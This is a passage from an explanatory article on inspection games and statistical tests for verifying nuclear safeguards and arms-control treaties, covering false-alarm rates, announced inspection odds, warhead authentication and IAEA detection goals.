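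They could not solve the resulting equations in general. They calculated equilibria in which the declarant either behaves honestly or takes one particular amount in the first period, and conjectured that equilibria have this form. The next table gives some of their results, along with the case of no time pressure, which is worked out from their formula. Mass is measured in units of the critical amount, the smallest amount worth stealing, and the inspector loses 1 if a theft goes undetected.

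| Extra loss if everything goes in the first period | First-period alarm threshold | Share taken in the first period | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 15% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 50% | 15% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 43% | 16% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 30% | 20% | 44% |

As early detection becomes more important, the inspector lowers the first-period threshold, and the declarant responds by delaying more of the theft. In the final test, the inspector still adds the two balances but gives less weight to the first, down to 0.82 in the last row. The probabilities of the two kinds of error change much less than the strategies do. Avenhaus and Zamir call the effect on performance negligible, though an increase in false alarms from 15% to 20% would probably matter to an honest operator.

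In these equilibria the declarant is free to stop partway but never does. Any first MUF high enough to make stopping attractive also leads the inspector to raise an alarm before the declarant can stop.

The error probabilities are high because the measurements in the example are poor. The reported figures imply that a single balance has a standard deviation about as large as the critical amount. The correlation between the balances is −0.6, so measurement error in the inventory between the two periods accounts for 60% of the variance of each balance. With better measurements, the trade-off between early and late alarms could be quite different.

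### Inspections between inventories

Taking a full inventory more often would also speed up detection, but it can disrupt production. The inspector can instead make a less thorough visit during the year, called an interim inspection, and has to choose when to make it.

*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) analyses a year with one interim inspection and a full inventory at the end. An inspection always detects a theft that began earlier, but not one that begins on the same date. The declarant wants to maximise the time until detection and the inspector wants to minimise it. Both sides choose their dates at the start of the year.

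Suppose the inspection can take place at the end of any of the first 11 months, with another check at the end of the year. If the inspector always came at the end of June, the declarant could take material at the start of January or just after the visit and hold it undetected for six months either way. The inspector should therefore randomise the date. A declarant who waits one more month, until the end of month *j*, loses a month of undetected possession but gains 12 − *j* months if the inspection happens then. The inspector makes the expected gain equal to the loss by inspecting at the end of month *j* with probability 1/(12 − *j*).

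This probability rises from 9% for January to 20% for July. The probabilities for these seven months add up to 94%, which leaves 6% for August. The inspector never comes after August, since a theft that began in the autumn would have little time left anyway. The average time to detection is 4.7 months instead of six. With more possible dates, it approaches 1/*e* of the year (*e* is about 2.718), or 4.4 months.

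This improvement depends on the declarant being unable to react to the visit. A declarant that can watch for the inspector can either start in January or wait and start immediately after the visit. The average times until detection for these two plans add up to a year, so at least one of them gives the declarant six months or more, however the inspector randomises.

Avenhaus, in *Applications of Inspection Games*, adds inspection errors to both versions. Suppose an interim inspection misses an earlier theft 20% of the time and almost never gives a false alarm. If the declarant can see the inspection, the best date for it is 5.3 months into the year, and the declarant can expect 6.7 months before detection. If the declarant cannot see it, the expected time before detection is 5.4 months.

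Avenhaus assumes that the declarant's gain grows in proportion to the time it holds the material undetected. The declarant then does best by being honest if the penalty exceeds the gain from 6.7 months of possession in the first case and 5.4 months in the second. Without an interim inspection, the penalty would have to exceed the gain from a full year. False alarms raise the required penalty, because an honest declarant suffers from them too and so has less to lose by cheating.

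### Tests that allow repeated looks

If a plant draws up a balance every month, the inspector will want to check the evidence each time, but every check is another chance of a false alarm. With independent balances, an inspector who applies a 5% threshold to the running total after each one has roughly a 12% chance of accusing an honest declarant within four months. If the checks continued forever, a false accusation would be certain.

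For a fixed number of independent tests, the inspector can divide the overall false-alarm probability, α, among them so that their probabilities of no false alarm multiply to 1 − α. With 12 monthly tests and an α of 5%, an equal division gives each test a false-alarm probability of about 0.43%.

An anytime-valid test limits the probability of a false alarm even if the number of looks isn't fixed in advance. An inspector can build one by multiplying the likelihood ratios of successive independent balances and raising an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, or 20 for an α of 5%. The product is never negative, and its average stays at 1 if the declarant is honest. If an honest declarant's product had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, stopping at that moment would give an average above 1, which is impossible. This limit on the probability of a false alarm is called Ville's inequality.

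Suppose the declarant removes one standard deviation of a monthly balance every month for a year, and the inspector uses that amount to calculate the likelihood ratios.

| Test | False-alarm probability | Detection within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| total, tested once after 12 months | 5% | 97% |
| each month's balance separately | 5% over 12 months | 47% |
| running likelihood ratio | at most 5% over any number of months | about 86% |

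The running ratio takes about seven months on average to detect this theft. The inspector accepts a lower probability of detecting it by the end of the year in exchange for an earlier alarm and being able to continue testing.

The same approach can work when the declarant also falsifies reports. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a Los Alamos study of a mixed oxide fuel plant, finds that procedures for a series of MUF values can often be adapted to MUF − *D*, and uses the adapted procedures to detect falsification spread over a long time.

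But the running ratio is weaker against a declarant who waits, because each honest month tends to lower it. A balance 3.5 standard deviations above zero would set off the alarm in the first month, but after ten typical honest months it would take about 8.5 standard deviations.

In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) find a similar trade-off in a more general setting. Players agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, see only each other's actions, and switch permanently to punishment when a test indicates a deviation. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever punishing an honest player and has a finite expected detection time, but it guarantees cooperation only against players who deviate in the same way in every round. If the players instead test separate blocks of rounds, cooperation also holds against deviations that change over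 time, but the probability of a false punishment over the whole game no longer has a fixed limit.

An inspector who expects the declarant to wait before stealing can restart the running ratio at 1 every quarter. A new test then covers a theft in the tenth month, but each quarter carries a false-alarm chance of up to 5%. Over ten years, the chance of accusing an honest plant at least once could reach 87%.

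## How many false alarms to accept, and what to announce

So far, the inspector has always fixed the false-alarm probability α first, often at 5%, and then looked for the test that guarantees the lowest miss probability, β(α). To choose α, the inspector has to consider the payoffs, which did not affect the choice of test once α was fixed.

### When honesty pays

Avenhaus gives the two sides these payoffs:

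| Outcome | Inspector | Declarant |
|---|---|---|
| honest declarant, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| honest declarant, false alarm | −*e* | −*f* |
| detected falsification | −*a* | −*b* |
| undetected falsification | −*c* | *d* |

All the letters stand for positive numbers. Avenhaus assumes that *e* < *a* < *c*, so for the inspector a false alarm is less bad than a detected violation, which is less bad than a missed one. He also assumes that *f* < *b*, which is reasonable if an honest declarant can clear its name after an alarm.

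An honest declarant can expect a payoff of −*f*α. A declarant who cheats can expect −*b*(1 − β) + *d*β, or −*b* + (*b* + *d*)β. Honesty therefore pays better if

β < (*b* − *f*α)/(*b* + *d*).

Only the ratios between *b*, *d* and *f* matter. Without false alarms, the limit on β is *b*/(*b* + *d*), which is 50% for a declarant whose gain from cheating equals the penalty and 10% for one whose gain is nine times the penalty. False alarms lower the limit because they make honesty less attractive, but usually not by much. If *f* is a tenth of *b*, an α of 5% lowers the 50% limit to 49.75%.

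In the earlier example with 100 cans of powder and 50 drums of scrap, the declarant wants to remove *M* = 200 g and the *D* statistic has a standard deviation σ_D of 71 g, so *M*/σ_D is 2.83. At an α of 5%, the miss probability is 12%. This test makes honesty the better choice for any declarant whose gain is less than about 7.4 times the penalty. A declarant with more to gain would cheat despite expecting to be caught 88% of the time.

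### Why honesty does not last without an announcement

Suppose the inspector decides whether to verify, using a test with fixed α and β, at the same time as the declarant decides whether to falsify. If false alarms were impossible, honesty would be stable whenever β was below the limit. Verifying an honest declarant would then leave the inspector no worse off, since Avenhaus leaves out the expense of the inspection itself.

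False alarms give an inspector who is sure the declarant is honest a reason not to verify, because verification could then only produce false accusations, at an average loss of *e*α. But a declarant who expects no verification can gain *d* by cheating. If the inspector expects cheating, it will verify, and then the declarant does better to be honest. Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would do better to change, so in equilibrium both randomise.

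The inspector verifies with the probability *p* that makes the declarant indifferent between honesty and cheating:

*p* = *d*/((*b* + *d*)(1 − β) − *f*α).

The declarant cheats with the probability *q* that makes the inspector indifferent about verifying:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *e*α/((*c* − *a*)(1 − β)).

With an α of 5%, a β of 12%, *d* = *b* and *f* = *b*/10, the inspector verifies 57% of the time. If the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation, 0.5 from a detected one and 0.1 from a false alarm, the declarant cheats about 1.1% of the time.

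If the test had almost no errors, *p* would fall to 50%, because a better test deters as much with fewer inspections. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, calls this kind of result a paradox of information: the better the verification technology, the less often the inspector uses it.

Avenhaus and Zamir find the same instability when the inspector always runs a test but chooses α at the same time as the declarant chooses whether to cheat. An inspector certain of honesty would set α to zero, which requires never raising an alarm. The declarant could then cheat safely.

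### Choosing α and announcing it

Avenhaus then changes the rules to inspector leadership, in which the inspector always verifies, chooses α, and credibly announces it before the declarant acts. The declarant compares its two expected payoffs for the announced α, and the inspector can work out in advance what the declarant will do.

The limit for honesty is a straight line on a graph of β against α. It falls slightly, from *b*/(*b* + *d*) at α = 0 to (*b* − *f*)/(*b* + *d*) at α = 1. The curve β(α) starts at 1, because a test that never raises an alarm misses everything, and falls to zero at α = 1.

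The curve is convex, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. For the *D* test, its slope at any point is minus the likelihood ratio at the alarm threshold, and this ratio falls as the inspector lowers the threshold to allow more false alarms. A convex curve that starts above a straight line and ends below it crosses the line exactly once. Call the value of α at the crossing α₀. For the *D* test, it is the solution of

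Φ(U(1 − α) − *M*/σ_D) = (*b* − *f*α)/(*b* + *d*).

If *d* = *b*, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1/2, so U(1 − α) must be about 2.83 and α₀ is about 0.2%. The next table gives the results for larger gains, still with *f* = *b*/10.

| Declarant's gain | β at the crossing | α₀ | Alarm if *D* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 50% | 0.2% | 200 g |
| 4*b* | 20% | 2.4% | 140 g |
| 9*b* | 9.9% | 6% | 109 g |
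| 19*b* | 4.9% | 12% | 83 g |

An inspector who uses a 5% false-alarm rate out of habit would accuse honest declarants needlessly often in the first two cases and fail to deter falsification in the last two.

The inspector's expected payoff jumps at α₀. With losses of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 as before and *d* = 9*b*, α₀ is about 6%. If the inspector announces an α just below that, the declarant cheats and the inspector's expected loss is about 0.55. At α₀ the declarant is honest and the expected loss is 0.006, all from false alarms. A higher α only adds false alarms, so α₀ is the inspector's best choice.

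At exactly α₀, the declarant is indifferent between honesty and cheating. It is still honest in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector could raise α slightly and make honesty strictly better. Avenhaus and Zamir recognise that indifference is not really deterrence, and point out that a slightly stricter test solves this.

The inspector benefits from making the announcement. If the two sides chose at the same time, the inspector would use the same test, with an α of 6%, but the declarant would cheat about 12% of the time and the inspector's expected loss would be about 0.07 instead of 0.006. The declarant's expected payoff is −*f*α₀ in both cases, so the announcement does not make it worse off.

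Avenhaus and Okada derive the same equation for tests that run over several periods, provided that the timing of an alarm doesn't affect the payoffs. They report that various international safeguards systems already use the leadership principle.

The inspector's own losses *a*, *c* and *e* do not appear in the equation for α₀. An inspector who dislikes false alarms can't simply be more lenient, because that would end deterrence, and has to change something else, such as the quality of the measurements. When *d* = 9*b*, halving σ_D reduces α₀ from 6% to less than one in 100,000. Doubling σ_D increases α₀ to 46%, so the inspector could deter cheating only by accusing nearly half of all honest declarants.

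A heavier penalty also helps. If *b* doubles while *d* and *f* stay the same, α₀ falls from 6% to less than 3%. An honest declarant benefits too, because it faces fewer false accusations. In their two-period game on material balances, Avenhaus and Zamir found numerically that both sides' expected payoffs rise with the penalty, except that the declarant's payoff falls at first, while the penalty is still very low.

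### If the inspector misjudges the declarant

To calculate α₀, the inspector needs to know *d*/*b*, which is a fact about another government's intentions. Suppose the inspector believes that *d* = 4*b* and announces an α of 2.4%, but the true gain is 9*b*. The declarant then has a 20% chance of escaping and can expect to gain about *b* by cheating, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.6. If the inspector announces 6% and the gain is only 4*b*, the unnecessary false alarms add less than 0.004 to its loss. With these losses, the 6% test is better if the inspector thinks there is more than about a 0.6% chance that the gain is 9*b*.

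Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, makes the same point about a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. The inspector challenges the other side if the measured size of an explosion is above a threshold. A threshold slightly off the best value can have very bad consequences, so Weissenberger considers some extra strictness natural.

Weissenberger then supposes the declarant may be one of three types. A complier is honest whatever the inspector does, a violator always cheats, and a deterrable declarant cheats only if the test is too weak. If there are no violators, an inspector that accepts every declaration without a test loses *c* whenever the declarant is deterrable, while one that tests at α₀ loses *e*α₀ on average. Testing is better if the probability of a deterrable declarant is above *e*α₀/*c*, which is 0.6% for *d* = 9*b* and the values of *e*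 and *c* used here. If the inspector is very confident that the declarant will comply anyway, it may do better to give up on deterrence and decide whether and how to test based on how likely it thinks each type is.

Weissenberger also considers the case *f* > *b*, in which a falsely accused complier is worse off than a caught violator, who may keep some of the benefits. The line on the graph then reaches zero before α reaches 1, and the curve may never cross it. In the example with *d* = 9*b* and *f* = 2*b*, the inspector can still deter the removal of 200 g, with an α₀ of about 7%. If 100 g were enough for the same gain, no threshold would deter the declarant.

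Smaller thefts are a problem even when *f* is low. A test with an α of 6%, designed to deter the removal of 200 g, misses a removal of 100 g about 55% of the time. This doesn't matter if 100 g is worthless to the declarant, as Avenhaus and Zamir assume for anything below a critical amount. But if 100 g brings half the gain of 200 g, or 4.5*b*, the declarant can expect to make about 2*b* by taking it. The inspector would have to solve the equation for each amount worth taking and use the largest α₀.

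The gain can also depend on the inspection scheme. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, account for the effect of verification on the value of evasion as well as on the probability of detection. For example, a state that fears a surprise visit may have to keep missiles in pieces or avoid training with them, which makes them less useful. An inspector who treats *d* as fixed would then underestimate how much inspections deter.

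### Whether the inspector will act on an alarm

If the announced test deters all falsification, every alarm is false. An inspector who understands this has no reason to accuse anyone when the alarm goes off. Weissenberger notes that an inspector who has induced the other side to comply is tempted to stop making challenges. A declarant who foresees this will not believe the announcement.

The inspector therefore needs a way to bind itself. A treaty could require a follow-up inspection after every alarm, so that nobody has to decide whether each one is credible. Such a rule would also protect the inspector against pressure from a state that wants a quiet exception.

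Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study enforcement without such commitment. In their model, an agent's compliance can lapse at random, but more effort makes lapses less likely, and a principal can check compliance only through costly inspections. In the principal's best equilibria, inspections are predictable and follow periodic cycles. The principal would benefit from being able to commit to random inspections, because the agent would then be easier to motivate to comply.

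A better test can make this problem worse. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, responds to American officials in the 1980s who wanted verification systems that left little uncertainty about Soviet compliance. An inspector's confidence in an alarm should depend on the likelihood ratio and the prior probability of cheating. A better system strengthens the evidence, but it also deters cheating, which gives the inspector more reason to suspect a measurement error.

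Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the declarant is cheating, and uses a test with an α of 5% and a β of 12%. After an alarm, the probability that the declarant is guilty is 66%. If a better test, with an α of 2% and a β of 5%, reduces the chance of cheating to 1% by deterrence, the probability of guilt after an alarm falls to 32%. The inspector is much better off with the second test, but would find it harder to justify an accusation. O'Neill concludes that officials should judge a system by how well it deters violations and avoids false alarms, since uncertainty after an alarm can be a sign that the system deters well.

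### Clearing an honest declarant

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Avenhaus, in his model of inspections during the year, assumes that the parties can always establish that a false alarm was false, at a fixed loss to each, and that inspections then continue. This may be realistic when a container appears to be missing, since the operator can produce it. When the apparent shortage is a few grams spread over 100 cans, another measurement may be no more conclusive than the first.

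If the parties could never clear up a false alarm, an honest declarant would suffer the full penalty (*f* = *b*). For *d* = 9*b*, α₀ would then rise only from 6.1% to 6.6%, so the inspector could still deter cheating with nearly the same test. But an honest declarant's expected loss would rise from 0.6% to 6.6% of the penalty, and a state that intended to comply might refuse to sign the treaty.

If the errors are random, the inspector can resolve many alarms by repeating the measurement. *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) proposes a procedure for checking whether objects presented as warheads are genuine. In its main example, a single test passes a genuine warhead 95% of the time and a fake 5% of the time. The inspector repeats the test on each object until it has three passes or four failures. This keeps the chance of rejecting a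 genuine warhead, which matters mainly to the host, below 0.1%, and the chance of accepting a fake, which matters mainly to the inspector, below 1%. A genuine warhead needs only 3.2 tests on average.

The number of tests grows quickly as fakes become harder to recognise. If a fake passed a single test half the time, meeting the same limits would take an average of 17.9 tests for a genuine warhead. Kütt and colleagues consider only statistical errors, and say that the effect of systematic errors needs more research. If a detector misreads a genuine warhead in the same way every time, repeating the test will produce the same false alarm, and the inspector would need a different instrument to clear the host.

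### What the declarant should not know

An inspector can announce the test and still withhold other information from the declarant. Sanborn (1990), in *Statistical Concepts of Deceit and Detection*, models a party that reports truthfully if it is complying with a treaty and falsifies its reports to hide any violation. How well it can hide a violation depends on what it knows about the inspector's information. Sanborn introduces the idea of perfect reporting and shows that the inspector can use the declared data against a violator whose reporting is not perfect.

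The likelihood ratio makes it clear how a false report can become evidence. Let *z* be the inspector's own data and *r* the declarant's report. With P₁ for falsification and P₀ for honesty, as before, the likelihood ratio for *z* and *r* together is

[P₁(*z*)/P₀(*z*)] × [P₁(*r* given *z*)/P₀(*r* given *z*)].

The left-hand factor is the evidence in the inspector's data alone, and the right-hand factor is what the report adds. A violator who knows *z* can choose *r* with the same probabilities as an honest declarant whose plant had produced the same data. This makes the right-hand factor 1, so the report adds nothing. A violator who doesn't know *z* will generally produce a report that fits *z* less well. The average logarithm of the right-hand factor is then positive, so on average the inspector has more evidence than if the violator had reported nothing.

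Knowing which items the inspector will measure can be enough for the declarant to evade detection. In the earlier example of 100 cans of powder, the inspector makes ten measurements, each difference has a standard deviation of 1 g, and α is 5%. The declarant wants to remove 100 g and takes equal amounts from every can it doesn't expect the inspector to measure.

| What the declarant knows about the draw | Detection by the *D* test |
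|---|---|
| nothing | 94% |
| five of the ten cans | 51% |
| all ten cans | 5% |

In the last case, the declarant leaves the ten cans alone, and the inspector's data are the same as an honest plant would produce. The declarant could do equally well without knowing the draw if it could see the inspector's readings before submitting its list, because it could then declare a figure close to the reading for each measured can. The inspector should therefore collect the full declaration before drawing the sample or revealing any readings.

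### Misreported reactor power

Sometimes a violator can predict the inspector's data without seeing them. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein (2010), in *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution*, simulate an example with antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit in huge numbers and that pass easily through shielding. A detector of about a cubic metre, tens of metres from the reactor, can count a few hundred to a few thousand of them a day. The count rate is proportional to the reactor's power and also depends on its fuel. At constant power, the count rate falls by about 10% over a typical 18-month fuel cycle as the reactor uses up uranium and produces plutonium.

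The inspector takes the operator's declared power and initial fuel, calculates how the count rate should change over the cycle, and compares this with the detector's counts. The test fits a curve to the calculated and measured series and raises an alarm if the level, slope or curvature differs too much.

In the simulated violation, the operator replaces ten partly used fuel assemblies with fresh ones, which removes 73 kg of plutonium-239 from the reactor. The fresh fuel emits slightly more antineutrinos, so the count rate is higher than the inspector expects. To hide this, the operator declares 1% more power than the reactor produces, which raises the expected rate. The table gives detection probabilities at an α of 5% for a detector that counts about 2,000 antineutrinos a day.

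| Data used | True power declared | Power overstated by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| first 90 days | 95% | 23% |
| first 250 days | 99% | 56% |
| all 500 days | 99.99% | 99% |

The false power figure works well at first because it brings the expected and measured rates closer together. But the different fuel also changes how the rate develops, which a constant 1% adjustment cannot offset. The two rates move apart later in the cycle, so the last 250 days give a detection probability of 73%, compared with 56% for the first 250. After the full 500-day cycle, the inspector has enough data to detect the swap despite the false figure, but the missing plutonium could be in a bomb much sooner.

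Bulaevskaya and Bernstein regard misreporting as a serious concern. They also point out that the operator has to make its false report agree with counts that the inspector collects and controls, and has to tailor it to the particular fuel removed. This constrains the operator much more than when the inspector has only the operator's own power records. In Sanborn's terms, the operator needs to know enough about the inspector's information to report consistently with it.

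Keeping the detector's data secret would probably not help much here, since a competent operator can calculate roughly what the counts will be. Measuring the antineutrinos' energies would help more. The energies also depend on the fuel, so a detector that recorded them could estimate power and fuel content together. Bulaevskaya and Bernstein expect this to reduce or even eliminate the benefit of lying about the power. But dividing the counts among energy ranges leaves fewer in each, so the inspector might need a larger detector.

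An honest error of the same size would weaken the test even more than the lie. If the detector counted 1% too few antineutrinos, normal operation would look more suspicious than the fuel swap, because the swap would partly cancel the error. If the threshold were set to give an honest operator a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test would detect the swap 0.4% of the time. The inspector can mostly avoid this by comparing the counts with those from an earlier cycle known to be normal, which returns the detection probability over 90 days to 95%.

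### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

An inspector can announce its test, α and the number of items it will measure, but keep secret which items these will be. If it kept α secret as well, it could fail to deter cheating even with a strict test. In the cans and drums example with *d* = 9*b*, a declarant who wrongly believed that α was 1% would expect to escape 31% of the time and would decide to cheat. The inspector would probably catch the declarant, but would have failed in its main aim of deterring the cheating.

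Announced inspection odds deter falsification only if the declarant cannot learn the result of the draw in time to act on it. Avenhaus gives an example from Munich's public transport. A passenger is indifferent between buying a ticket and risking a fine when the chance of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures roughly satisfied this rule, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. According to Avenhaus, one likely reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked, so their chance of being caught was lower than the overall frequency of inspections suggested.

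For inspections over time, von Stengel describes a solution that Maschler studied in the 1960s. At the start of each period, a "roulette wheel" with known odds determines whether the inspector visits. The declarant can check that the odds are as announced, but has to choose whether to violate before it learns the result. Drawing the whole year's schedule in front of the declarant would also prove that the odds were fair, but would reveal the inspection dates.

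In the game with two periods and one inspection that Dresher's work inspired, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3, whether or not it announces that probability. Suppose that when a violation goes undetected, the declarant gains 1 and the inspector loses 1, and that when it is detected, the declarant loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. Without an announcement, the declarant violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is also 2/3. If the inspector announces the probability and commits to it, the declarant is honest in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspection has already been used, so the expected loss falls to 1/3. In longer games, the declarant likewise stays honest until the inspections run out. Announcing the probabilities therefore reduces the inspector's expected loss, but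 it cannot deter violations once both sides know that no inspections are left.

To choose items instead of dates, the two sides can draw them together after the declaration is final. For 100 containers numbered 0 to 99, each side can write a number in that range and seal it in an envelope. They then open both envelopes, add the numbers, and subtract 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The result is the number of the selected container. If either side chose its number at random, every container has an equal chance of selection, whatever the other side wrote. Repeating this and ignoring repeats gives a sample that neither side could have predicted or controlled.

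The order of choices can also protect the inspector when the declarant has to prepare the equipment. In one version of the warhead procedure, the host secretly loads the detectors with counts beforehand, so that a genuine warhead brings each total to an agreed value without revealing the design. A dishonest host could load some detectors differently to make a fake look genuine. Kütt and colleagues therefore have the host prepare all the detectors first and let the inspector decide which to use on which object. Because the host doesn't know which detector will be used on the fake, loading them unequally can't help the host cheat and may reveal the attempt.

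## What the tests can establish about treaty compliance

The calculations so far assumed values for the amount the inspector wants to detect, the time allowed and the acceptable error probabilities. Treaties rarely state these numbers. The agreements that the IAEA signs with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty give the aim of inspection as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but they don't define "timely" or "significant".

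### From a treaty duty to detection goals

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the numbers to a committee of technical experts that advises the IAEA. After several years of work, the committee proposed values in 1977 for the quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. It called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and the agency accepted them as such.

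A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material needed to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The detection time depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The table combines the IAEA's current quantities and conversion times with the timeliness goals that Cochran reports for 2005.

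| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | one month |
| plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | three months |
| low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

The shortest conversion time looks realistic. By Cochran's estimate, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. A state could therefore finish its bomb parts well within the one-month goal for detection. Cochran adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop the state.

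The quantities are also disputed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. Reducing the quantity from 8 kg to 1 kg would lower the detection probability from 85% to 9% in the earlier example, where the material unaccounted for (MUF) has a standard deviation σ of 3 kg.

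The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90% when it calculates sample sizes. The actual probability can be lower if the instrument fails to detect a falsified item. The agency usually keeps α very small, for example 1%, to limit the false alarms it has to investigate.

### Eight kilograms in a large plant

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. Japan's long-delayed plant at Rokkasho would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at its design capacity, according to power company figures reported by SRS Watch (2023), an American campaign group. The IAEA expects the error in a material balance at such a plant to have a standard deviation of about 1%, a figure it set in the 1970s from operating experience.

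If we apply it to a year's throughput, σ is 66 kg. A loss of 8 kg is then only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and with α at 5% the test on MUF detects it with probability

Φ(8/66 − 1.645) = 6.4%.

An inspector who ignored the data and raised an alarm at random one year in 20 would detect a loss of 8 kg almost as often as the test does. A loss would have to be 3.29 × 66 = 217 kg, or 27 significant quantities, for the test to have a 95% chance of detecting it. For the test to detect a loss of 8 kg with the same probability, the plant would have to reduce σ from 66 kg to 2.4 kg, less than 0.04% of its throughput.

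More frequent balances help only a little. If the error shrank in proportion to the throughput, σ for a single month would be 5.5 kg. But with 12 monthly tests sharing an overall α of 5%, each would detect the removal of 8 kg during its month only 12% of the time. Even this is optimistic, because the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant doesn't shrink over a shorter period.

The same relative error is much less of a problem in a small plant. The WAK plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which operated from 1971 to 1990, produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, according to PNNL, an American national laboratory. A 1% error would be 3 kg, the same as in the earlier example, where the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg was 85%.

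Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts his argument that the goals are reasonable criteria for whether safeguards are effective. If they are only guidelines for planning, as a committee said in 1977, missing them is weaker evidence that safeguards are ineffective. But the agency would then need another way to show that its inspections at these plants work.

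Inspectors also use methods that don't depend on a material balance. They seal containers, install cameras, check that the plant matches its declared design, and wipe surfaces to look for unexpected particles. At plants with large amounts of plutonium, the IAEA's standard agreement allows continuous inspection, in which inspectors witness important operations and record data as the plant runs. They may also visit several plants at once, so that a state can't fill a gap in one by borrowing material from another.

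Cameras and seals don't become weaker as throughput grows, because a broken seal is just as visible on a tank with a tonne of plutonium as on one with a kilogram. But their miss probability is hard to quantify, because it depends on whether the operator has found a route they don't cover.

CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese anti-nuclear group's page on the country's plutonium, reports that the Japanese government responds to criticism about MUF by pointing to surveillance and seals. CNIC replies that material balances are still the core of IAEA safeguards, and that yearly shortfalls below 8 kg can add up to more than 8 kg. Because surveillance and seals might also reveal a theft, 6.4% is not the overall chance of catching one at a plant like Rokkasho. But most of the assurance there would have to come from these methods, and nobody can calculate their error probabilities from measurement data.

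### Treaties that count items

Other treaties limit things that inspectors can count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the START treaties covered missiles and their launchers, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) covered equipment such as tanks. An inspector who sees 40 missiles can record 40 without estimating σ.

A state that lies about its missiles is also likely to understate them, whereas most of the earlier examples involved overstated plutonium. A state that wants extra missiles declares fewer than it has, and an inspector who checks the list will find every missile on it. O'Neill gives an early example from the INF Treaty, when American sources worried that the declared Soviet inventory did not match the CIA's production records.

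Suppose a state lists 500 missiles by serial number and keeps 25 more off the list. If an inspector could check the serial numbers of 30 missiles drawn at random from all 525, there would be a 78% chance of finding at least one unlisted missile. But the inspector has no list of all 525, so the extra missiles can escape detection in the same way as the unlisted container of plutonium.

Inspectors also have to establish what an object is. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspector has to know which chemical is in a drum before using its weight to check a declared quantity. The problem is worse when permitted and forbidden activities use the same equipment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for AI agreements, gives the example of a fermenter that could produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still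 has no international verification system, which Daley attributes partly to this problem and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

Few of the treaties that counted weapons have survived. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. The CFE Treaty has not formally ended, but it has had little practical effect since 2023, when Russia left and the NATO members then suspended their participation. The first START treaty expired in 2009, and New START, the last in the series, expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remain in force.

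Even while New START was in force, it counted only deployed strategic weapons. It did not limit warheads in storage, shorter-range weapons or retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

### A threshold that the parties negotiate

The American and Soviet treaties limited missiles and bombers instead of warheads partly because it's hard to check that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to compare an object with a genuine reference while recording very little about either.

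Researchers sent pulses of neutrons through a thin foil of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the genuine warhead, and through a plate of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs 8.8-electronvolt neutrons, which in this apparatus reach the detector about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The electronics counted only neutrons that arrived between 54 and 58 microseconds after the pulse or in a later window, where neither kind of uranium has a strong absorption line. Dividing the first count rate by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam rises.

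The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium, with a standard error of 0.008, and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, with a standard error of 0.016. The difference of 0.110 has a standard error of √(0.008² + 0.016²), or 0.018, so the two ratios differ by about six standard errors.

An inspector also needs a threshold for rejecting an object, which this result does not provide. Kowitt and colleagues expect treaty negotiators to fix the threshold in advance, along with the time windows and the measuring time. The next table compares possible thresholds, each given as the number of standard errors by which an object's ratio must exceed the reference for the inspector to reject it. The last column is for a hypothetical fake with enough uranium-235 to halve the difference.

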